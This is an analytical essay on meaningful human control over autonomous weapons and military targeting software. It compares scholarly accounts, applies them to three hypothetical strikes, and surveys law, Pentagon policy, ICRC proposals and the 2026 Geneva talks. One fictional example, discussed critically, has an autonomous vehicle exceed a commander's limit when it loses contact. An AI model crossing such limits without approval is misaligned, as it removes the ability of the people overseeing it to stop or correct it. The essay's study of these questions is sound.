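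Roff and Moyes are stricter about the level at which people exercise control. A general who approves a campaign does not, by doing so, control each attack in it. They base this on a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They take this to mean that a human must judge each attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

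This rule depends on what counts as one attack. If a week-long search of a province were a single attack, one order on the first day would satisfy the rule. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way, but they acknowledge that the law does not settle how far apart an attack's targets may be or how long it may last.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start instead from weapons that armed forces already use. They imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea at what or why.

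Horowitz and Scharre require operators to make informed, conscious decisions, which excludes a person who just reacts to a light. Operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Developers must also have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the military must have trained the operators properly. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see can meet this standard, because the pilot makes a judgement, even though all the information behind it comes from sensors and computers.

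Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners that demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. They reply that people have fought without either since at least the catapult, and that a standard hardly anyone has ever met cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy. This is a good objection to requiring "full" awareness, but a weaker one to requiring a way to abort, because a catapult's crew could not recall the stone but had at least chosen roughly where it would land.

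### Control as responding to reasons

A checklist doesn't explain why its items amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for an explanation in philosophers' work on when people are responsible for what they do. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory, people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and would respond to strong reasons to act differently. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to. That person lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires.

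Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over systems of people and machines. The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the system would detect any children at the target, and the attack would change in response, but it would not report children when none were there.

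Tracking therefore depends on what would have happened in other circumstances as well as on what did happen. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, software tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Such software would fail the tracking condition even when its answers were right. Similarly, an attack that kills only fighters may fail the condition if it would have gone ahead with civilians there.

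The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be present at the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but the driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know that a detector fails in snow but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the detector. Together they have the required knowledge and acceptance of responsibility, but they don't satisfy the condition because no one person has both.

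An attack can be under control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this an unlawful but deliberate attack, for which the commander is clearly guilty. Their test therefore depends heavily on whose reasons count as relevant, a question they leave partly to moral and political argument.

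### Control spread across the targeting cycle

In *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that most of this debate focuses on the wrong person. Her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in targeting. She describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation on weapons. The pilot flies to where a satellite-guided bomb can reach it. The computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

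Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have examined and approved the target before the pilot acts, although the pilot, viewed alone, looks uncomfortably like someone who presses a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across many people in the targeting cycle, and that the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

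Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, takes a similar view of autonomous weapons, arguing that a force could lawfully use them in many situations if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody has to be present at the moment of attack, but doubt that current procedures are enough. A general would have to consider the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it could operate within the law in that place, how much supervision it needed, whether staff could switch it off, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators were trained. The general may be unable to assess all of this even if a rule requires it.

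Ekelhof's description of military practice is convincing, but spreading control among many people can dilute it, as it apparently did at Minab. Her approach would help investigators find where control failed, but it does not specify how much control is enough. She accepts that "meaningful human control" may still be useful for setting that threshold.

### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to drop the word "control". They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argue that such oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and gives the enemy a communications link to jam. They propose treating machines more like subordinates under mission command, free to choose how to act within the commander's purpose and limits. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a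 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that commanders write instructions in advance, much as patients do for their future medical care.

Their one worked example is fictional and involves no attack. A driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to stay hidden and to consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the message later arrives.

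Most people would want the vehicle to do that. They might feel differently about a weapon that lost contact, found no target inside its search area, and went 7 per cent beyond it to serve the commander's broader purpose. Hepworth and colleagues say that commanders must delegate within tested limits. But in their example the machine crosses a limit when nobody can stop it, which shows why a commander might refuse to give a weapon the same freedom.

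Hepworth and colleagues also attack a fairly narrow version of control. Roff insists that "meaningful human control" always meant human processes and rules rather than physical control over a weapon, which nobody has had after releasing one, "from slings to long bows to nuclear weapons". Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would count as control in her sense. The main difference is that they would let a machine interpret its orders, while Roff and Moyes would restrict this by requiring an order before each attack.

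### The accounts applied to three cases

The differences are easier to see when each account has to judge the same facts.

In the first case, an officer has 20 seconds to approve an attack on a man whom software has listed as a suspected fighter. The officer sees a name and a score but not the reasons for the listing, and nobody else has checked the listing. This resembles what +972's sources said about Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes their account.

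In the second, a warship's crew expects a missile attack and switches the air defence to automatic. The software fires at anything it classifies as an incoming missile, while a trained sailor watches and can turn it off. No friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

In the third, an officer launches a munition with one warhead to search four square kilometres for 20 minutes. It attacks only one type of military radar and destroys itself if it finds none. Staff have studied the area, but nobody can recall the munition once it is launched.

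Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept supervised air defence and weapons that nobody can call back after launch. The other verdicts come from applying each account's wording to these facts.

| Account | Quick approval of a listed man | Automatic air defence | Munition searching for a radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No control: the officer cannot see why he is listed | Unsettled: depends on what counts as one attack | Probably controlled: one launch, one attack, a known area |
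| Roff and Moyes | No control: a person fires on a computer's cue | Controlled for one salvo, but not if left on indefinitely | Controlled if the timer counts as a way to intervene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No control: too little information to judge whether it is lawful | Controlled | Controlled if the operator understands the weapon's limits |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No control, unless commanders knowingly accepted the errors | Controlled while the sky holds only missiles | Controlled only if nothing in the area would be a reason to hold fire |
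| Ekelhof | No control: nobody made the critical decision earlier | Controlled if people set and reviewed the rules for its use | Controlled if staff did the usual targeting work |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Possibly controlled, if a commander delegated within tested limits | Controlled | Controlled |

The case with a human decision on every target has the least meaningful human control under nearly all these accounts. The sailor and the officer with the munition let software choose what to hit, but they know much more about what it will do and what else is nearby.

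Small changes to the facts would reverse several verdicts. If an analyst had spent a day on the listed man's file, Horowitz and Scharre would let the officer rely on the analyst's work, as they let a pilot rely on the work of colleagues, and Ekelhof would say the critical decision was made in the analyst's office. If a friendly jet were approaching the warship, the air defence would have the same problem that led Patriot to shoot down the Tornado. If the munition searched a whole province for two weeks, Article 36 and Roff and Moyes would probably both reject it.

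The exception in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first verdict matters because officers reportedly knew of Lavender's 10 per cent error rate. If senior commanders understood that rate and decided to accept it, the system did what they wanted, and they controlled it even though the officer at the screen did not. That would strengthen the case for holding the commanders responsible.

Hepworth and colleagues' account is the least helpful in the case of the listed man. They want to extend command to all military AI, but they don't explain what would make a commander's limits too loose. A commander could set a maximum error rate of 10 per cent, test the software against it and claim to have exercised command.

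### Is the standard too vague to apply?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that "meaningful human control" might become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find broad agreement that human control matters but disagreement about what makes it meaningful. Roff complains that the standard keeps changing and that years of debate have brought little clarity.

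Roff and Moyes expected some of this. They use "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments still have to decide what kind of control is necessary, which they regard as a political decision. The laws of war already contain equally loose terms, such as "excessive" civilian harm, but officers and lawyers apply them, and everyone can recognise some clear violations.

The three cases partly support this reply. Five of the six accounts find no control over the attack on the listed man, with one exception for knowing commanders, and they give overlapping reasons. A standard with no content would not produce that much agreement. The accounts disagree more about how long air defence may stay on and how large an area one munition may search, and a government would need those details to write a rule.

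Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes assessing a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography can be measured. A rule might, for example, allow the weapon 20 minutes and four square kilometres. These numbers would be partly arbitrary, like a speed limit, and a limit that is safe in a desert would be reckless in a town. But they would be harder to evade than a requirement for "meaningful" control, which a government can endorse without changing anything it does.

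### Can anyone keep control at machine speed?

A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appeared on a ship's radar 24 kilometres away would arrive in 80 seconds. If eight came together, a sailor judging them one by one would have ten seconds for each. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* likewise argues that requiring a person to authorise each attack would count as control but cancel the advantage of autonomy.

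The usual reply is that people can exercise control earlier. The sailor cannot judge each missile, but the captain can find out whether any airliner will pass in the next hour and turn the system off before one does. This works when someone can predict what the system will encounter, as the captain can. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, similarly thinks autonomous weapons may suit the open ocean or high altitude but not close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

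The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for limiting human control when the target is a person on a target list than when it is an incoming missile, because there is usually no deadline for striking a listed person.

A more troubling version of the objection is that operators may lose the habit of judging. What they notice depends on the screen, and the experiments on deference suggest that the software's advice influences what they think of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the results. More time would not fix this, and earlier control would not fully fix it, because the people who set the limits also use software to understand the battlefield. The worry is serious, but it does not prove control impossible. If it did, the F-16 pilot's superiors would have lost control as soon as they began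 to rely on computers.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 50 of every 1,000 attacks and a machine does so in 10. Insisting on human control seems perverse if it means 40 more wrongful attacks. Roff similarly criticizes campaigners who would prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate weapon because a person released the bomb, a preference she calls "wrong-headed" at best.

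Ramos knows from experience how badly people can judge. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they engaged the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. This happened even though he had air support, working radios and elite troops, and his sources all agreed.

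He still wants people to make the decision, because he thinks machines can compute but not judge. His own case supports this less well than he suggests, since the human judgement was wrong. He also thinks that software that merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. If so, an officer with better warnings might do better than either an officer or a machine alone.

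If a detector almost never mistakes a lorry for a launcher in the conditions where the force is using it, there is less need for one kind of control, having a person recheck every label. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count that accuracy in the system's favour, because a system that gets the facts right can respond to reasons that depend on them.

But identifying a target is only part of deciding to attack. Nobody would have had a better reason to attack the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if the drone had been more accurate. Accuracy also does not settle how many civilian deaths a target is worth, or whether to stop because the enemy has asked for a truce.

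The figure of 10 in 1,000 is also an average from past attacks, and the enemy may learn to fool the software. If that happens, the force will need someone who notices and can withdraw the weapon. So a machine that makes fewer errors needs fewer checks on each target, but it needs as much control as before over its purpose, its limits and when to stop using it.

### When nobody is responsible

A lower error rate also does not determine who is responsible for the 10 wrongful attacks that remain. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

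Suppose the munition mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one and kills two technicians. The programmer followed good practice, the testers had no weather radar of that kind to test against, and the officer stayed within the approved limits. Nobody can sensibly punish the munition, and each person can truthfully say the error was not theirs.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that such gaps exist, because a chain of people always leads to the weapon's deployment. People do make those decisions, but it doesn't follow that any of them knew enough, or had enough control, to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real capacity to act otherwise. If a government names an officer as responsible for everything the munition does, it may punish that officer unfairly, or a court may refuse to convict.

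Treating weapons as tools narrows the accountability gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who fails to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime can be guilty, but only if the commander had effective control over that subordinate. The doctrine is poorly suited to munitions because they cannot commit crimes. Roff and Moyes therefore want courts to treat a munition as the commander's instrument, and to use or develop offences such as recklessness and dereliction of duty where existing ones don't apply. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. A handler may be guilty of failing to train or look after the animal, which is not itself prosecuted.

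Some accidents would still be nobody's fault, as with ordinary weapons, where a bomb's fin can fail even though everyone did their job. One could argue that 10 blameless accidents are better than 50 wrongful attacks for which somebody can be punished, and they surely are better for the people who would otherwise die. A state can also compensate families without finding anyone at fault.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have the best answer to this. They argue that tracing is mainly meant to ensure that somebody understands the weapon and feels answerable for it beforehand, rather than to find someone to blame. That person then has a reason to ask whether the district contains a weather radar. If nobody feels answerable, the error rate may not stay at 10. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. That did not help the two wounded men, but an officer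 who expects to have to accept responsibility in this way has a strong reason to check first.

### Does it matter who decides to kill?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, even if the machine made no errors and someone always took responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list the Holy See among those who hold this view. Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" in each attack. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons without meaningful human control violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

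According to the argument from dignity, killing someone is so grave that the person is owed at least the attention of another human being who could recognise a reason to spare them. On this view, software that matches a body to a profile cannot recognise the person as a person, so it treats them as an object to sort, even if they are a lawful target and a soldier would also have fired.

Critics reply that people in war have seldom received that attention. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and having a human aim the gun does not make the dead soldiers any better off. Roff thinks that talk of dignity often disguises a question about which tasks a commander may delegate to someone or something else. She adds that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when fighting is justified, has never required killers to be physically close to those they kill.

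The comparison with artillery weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, but those who object on grounds of dignity can answer that shelling doesn't respect its victims either, and that machines would make such killing routine. They can also point out that a gunner decides to attack a particular trench, while an officer who sends an autonomous drone to hunt for people in a wood has not decided to attack anyone in particular.

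If this argument is sound, it applies unevenly to the three cases. It has no force against air defence that shoots at missiles, since no one is aboard them. It has some force against the munition, because a radar usually has a crew. It applies most strongly to the listed man. A human officer approved his death, but spending twenty seconds on a name and a score is not deliberating about a person. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons because they kill without human thought should therefore object to that approval for the same reason.

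The hardest question for those who put dignity first is how many lives it is worth. In the earlier example, insisting on human decisions would lead to 40 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000, and the civilians in danger might well prefer the machine. A defender can reply that the figures are invented and that better software could advise people without replacing them. That reply is reasonable today, but it doesn't address the case in which the machine is safer on its own. Someone who still insists on human decisions in that case believes that letting a machine decide can be a serious wrong even when fewer people die, and experiments on error rates could not settle whether they are right.

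## What the laws of war and governments require

No rule in the laws of war specifically forbids a machine from selecting a target. The treaties put duties on states and people, whatever equipment they use. An officer who bombs a fuel lorry because software marked it as a launcher therefore faces the same legal questions as one who misread a photograph. Those questions are harder to answer when nobody can find out why the software marked the lorry.

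### Checking a target before attacking it

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

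States usually understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may have two minutes to check a launcher whose crew is about to fire, but weeks to check a factory. A hasty check is much easier to excuse for the launcher. Headquarters wanting 1,000 strikes that day would be a weak defence, because headquarters chose the pace.

It is less clear whether accepting a software label counts as verification. Commanders may rely on other people's reports, and lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. A label from a well-tested detector can be part of that information. But verifying a claim normally requires some evidence besides the claim itself, and an officer who sees only the detector's box and score has no other evidence.

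The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes a hypothetical scenario. At 2.47 am an allied country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and neither has met the allied analysts who spent 16 hours studying the site. The target is one of seven on a list. If all seven had the same score, the scores were well calibrated and the errors were independent, there would be a 35 per cent chance that at least one was wrong. The law sets no minimum score, so the commander must judge whether 0.94 is enough.

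The Cove's article suggests five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". That is a good test, though thirty seconds is probably too little time to find new evidence.

If a military has a program that can check every target on a list against public maps in an hour, it will struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible after a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

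### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of the protocol, from which the British campaign group took its name, requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The legal review is easier for a shell than for a detector. A shell tested on a range will behave much the same elsewhere. But a detector can fail in conditions unlike those in its tests, so a reviewer can only sensibly approve it for similar conditions. Engineers may also retrain the detector after the review, as Maven's did overnight for Ukraine, in which case the lawyers have not reviewed the version in use.

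A government may decide that decision-support software which only recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, and so does not need a review under Article 36. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to Article 36 reviews. An article in The Cove reports that scholars are still debating whether decision-support software needs a fresh review each time its underlying model is updated, retrained or replaced, and calls for Australia to publish a rule on when it does. Reviewing every small update would be impractical, but a force could require a review whenever the software's error rate on a fixed set of test images moved by more than an agreed amount.

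### What a commander must have known

Command responsibility for a subordinate's war crimes requires both effective control and knowledge. Under Additional Protocol I, it is enough that commanders "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a lower standard for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

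The difference matters when software errors are hard to see. In the Čelebići case in 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders are not liable merely for failing to seek information; information available to them must have put them on notice. On that reading, a commander whose staff record dead civilians as destroyed launchers is safer from prosecution than one who keeps accurate statistics. Under the "should have known" standard, never asking for the error rate could count against the commander.

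Prosecutors must also prove that a subordinate committed a crime before they can hold the commander responsible for it. An officer might order a strike on a civilian bus because they honestly believe software that labels it a military target. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent or, according to some courts, recklessness. If the officer had neither, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however bad the software was.

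A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander directly of launching attacks the commander knew were indiscriminate. Evidence about error rates would then be central, so it matters legally whether Israeli officers knew, as +972's sources said, that a tenth of the people Lavender marked were not militants. But the law does not specify what error rate makes an attack indiscriminate.

Better records would make it harder for commanders to claim ignorance. The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item aloud. A commander who had acknowledged that nobody knew where the training data came from could hardly deny knowing this later. Under the protocol, states are also responsible for everything their armed forces do, and may owe compensation for violations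 even if no court convicts anyone.

### The view that existing law is enough

Russia contends that existing law already governs autonomous technology, according to the legal news site Jurist. A reasonable argument for this is that using a weapon that cannot tell launchers from lorries in a town full of lorries is already unlawful, and that an officer who approves targets without checking them already breaches the duty to verify. In addition, a treaty written around today's software might ban a later weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

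Most governments at the UN's recent talks on the subject replied that nobody had designed these laws for automated targeting decisions. They have a point, because the protocol's text does not settle whether a munition may search for 20 minutes or two weeks, or whether a force must log what its software recommended. Russia has an interest in the outcome of the talks, since it apparently already uses drones that no operator can recall.

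The existing rules seem adequate for judging the worst conduct, but they are much less useful to an engineer or commander who wants to know in advance what is allowed. Governments have tried to provide that guidance through their own policies.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition.

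The directive also requires testing to provide confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request more input from the operator. Its designers should use technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, a stricter rule than anything Article 36 spells out. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt, provided they shoot at objects and not at people.

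It is uncertain how often these reviews take place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* addresses part of this complaint by requiring the secretary to give notice of waivers.

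The directive's largest gap is that it covers only weapons, which excludes Maven. A munition that searches for one radar may therefore need six approvals, while software that proposes hundreds of targets a day needs none under the directive. The Pentagon's general AI principles cover such software, but they set only broad standards such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the most influential military software under the strictest rules. But senior officials could not review every update to a program with more than 100,000 users, so they would probably have to approve types of change and leave the rest to testers.

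### The presidential order and the Senate's draft

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews of the text after that. The Pentagon had apparently published no new version by early December, so the 2023 directive still seems to be in force.

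The order is mainly about adopting AI faster. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" only in a claim that America's competitors neglect it. It says commanders remain accountable, but in a passage about censorship, surveillance and Americans' privacy. It covers the laws of war only through a general requirement to follow applicable law.

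Other parts of the Pentagon are moving ahead before the rewrite is finished. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drones and robots should start work by 1 October 2027, and that a nominee for its commander is due by 7 January.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's human-judgement standard and reviews into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that restores manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would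 also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

The records might be the most useful of these. Central Command could not establish whether AI had contributed to its 2024 strikes in Iraq, which a log would have shown. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds.

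The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). One section covers standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The wider rules in the committee's June draft will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

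### Britain, NATO and China

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. A separate British rulebook from 2024, which The Cove cites, requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI more generally. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

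The Cove's article treats the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related, since all of them rest on the same law and differ mainly in procedures, training and records. These differences can still cause trouble in a coalition. Australia has not chosen between the formulas in its published doctrine, so in practice an Australian officer who uses an ally's targeting software works to the standard that ally built into it.

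China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it runs without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, and using one would already be illegal. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

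Many real weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these definitions. For example, a munition that searches four square kilometres for a military radar and cannot be recalled does not meet the definition of acceptable, because people cannot suspend it. It does not meet the definition of unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn while operating. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

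### The Red Cross's proposed bans and limits

The ICRC has asked since 2021 for a treaty with two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Limits would apply to all the rest:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.
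- Its user must restrict how long, how widely and how many times it can attack.
- Its user may employ it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

These limits are much more definite than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement. Three of them would each have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia attack, because a propane tank is not military by nature, the petrol station was in a city, and nobody could call the drone off. The limits might also rule out the radar-hunting munition, because nobody can switch it off. Armed forces that expect jamming will object to that restriction.

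| | Central requirement | What it covers | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapons only | No |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons, with separate rules for other AI | No |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Military AI generally | Not specified |
| China | A ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Autonomous weapons | No, if people can suspend the weapon |
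| ICRC proposal | Two bans, and limits on everything else | Autonomous weapons | No, but people must be able to intervene |

None of the rules for autonomous weapons would apply when someone takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on a man from a target list, because a person formally makes the decision. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not apply either.

### The Geneva review conference

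Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. To prepare for the convention's review conference in November 2026, the ICRC wrote a working paper in August on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026) and a blog post, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

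Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the country had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient.

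On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The conference did not authorise negotiations on a treaty. Members will wait until the experts have drafted the text to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and Stop Killer Robots called it diluted. It is progress that the experts now have a text to produce. But leaving open whether the text will be binding may affect what goes into it, because a government can accept stricter wording in a voluntary document than in a treaty. Even if the text is strict, the United States and Russia can still refuse to make it binding.

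The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as the supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did. Such a treaty might put pressure on states outside it, but it would not bind the countries doing most to develop these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes an American concern that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Any text the experts write will also leave out software like Maven and Lavender, because the experts are considering only weapons that attack without human intervention.

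### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

Later talks between the two countries covered more topics but produced less in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions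 made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

Promising human involvement is different from promising human control. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, but most scholars of meaningful human control would deny that the officer controls it. Neither government has proposed a way to check what the other does, and inspectors would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires human permission to attack. The incident channel may be more useful for now, because a call explaining that a drone malfunctioned could stop a retaliatory strike.

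### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon used inside Maven, tried to limit the model's use by contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The government ended the company's federal contract on 27 February, according to The Cove, and designated it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

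Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a company able to influence a model in wartime was a security risk. Trump's June order made the second point policy by requiring contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy, though waivers of up to a year are available.

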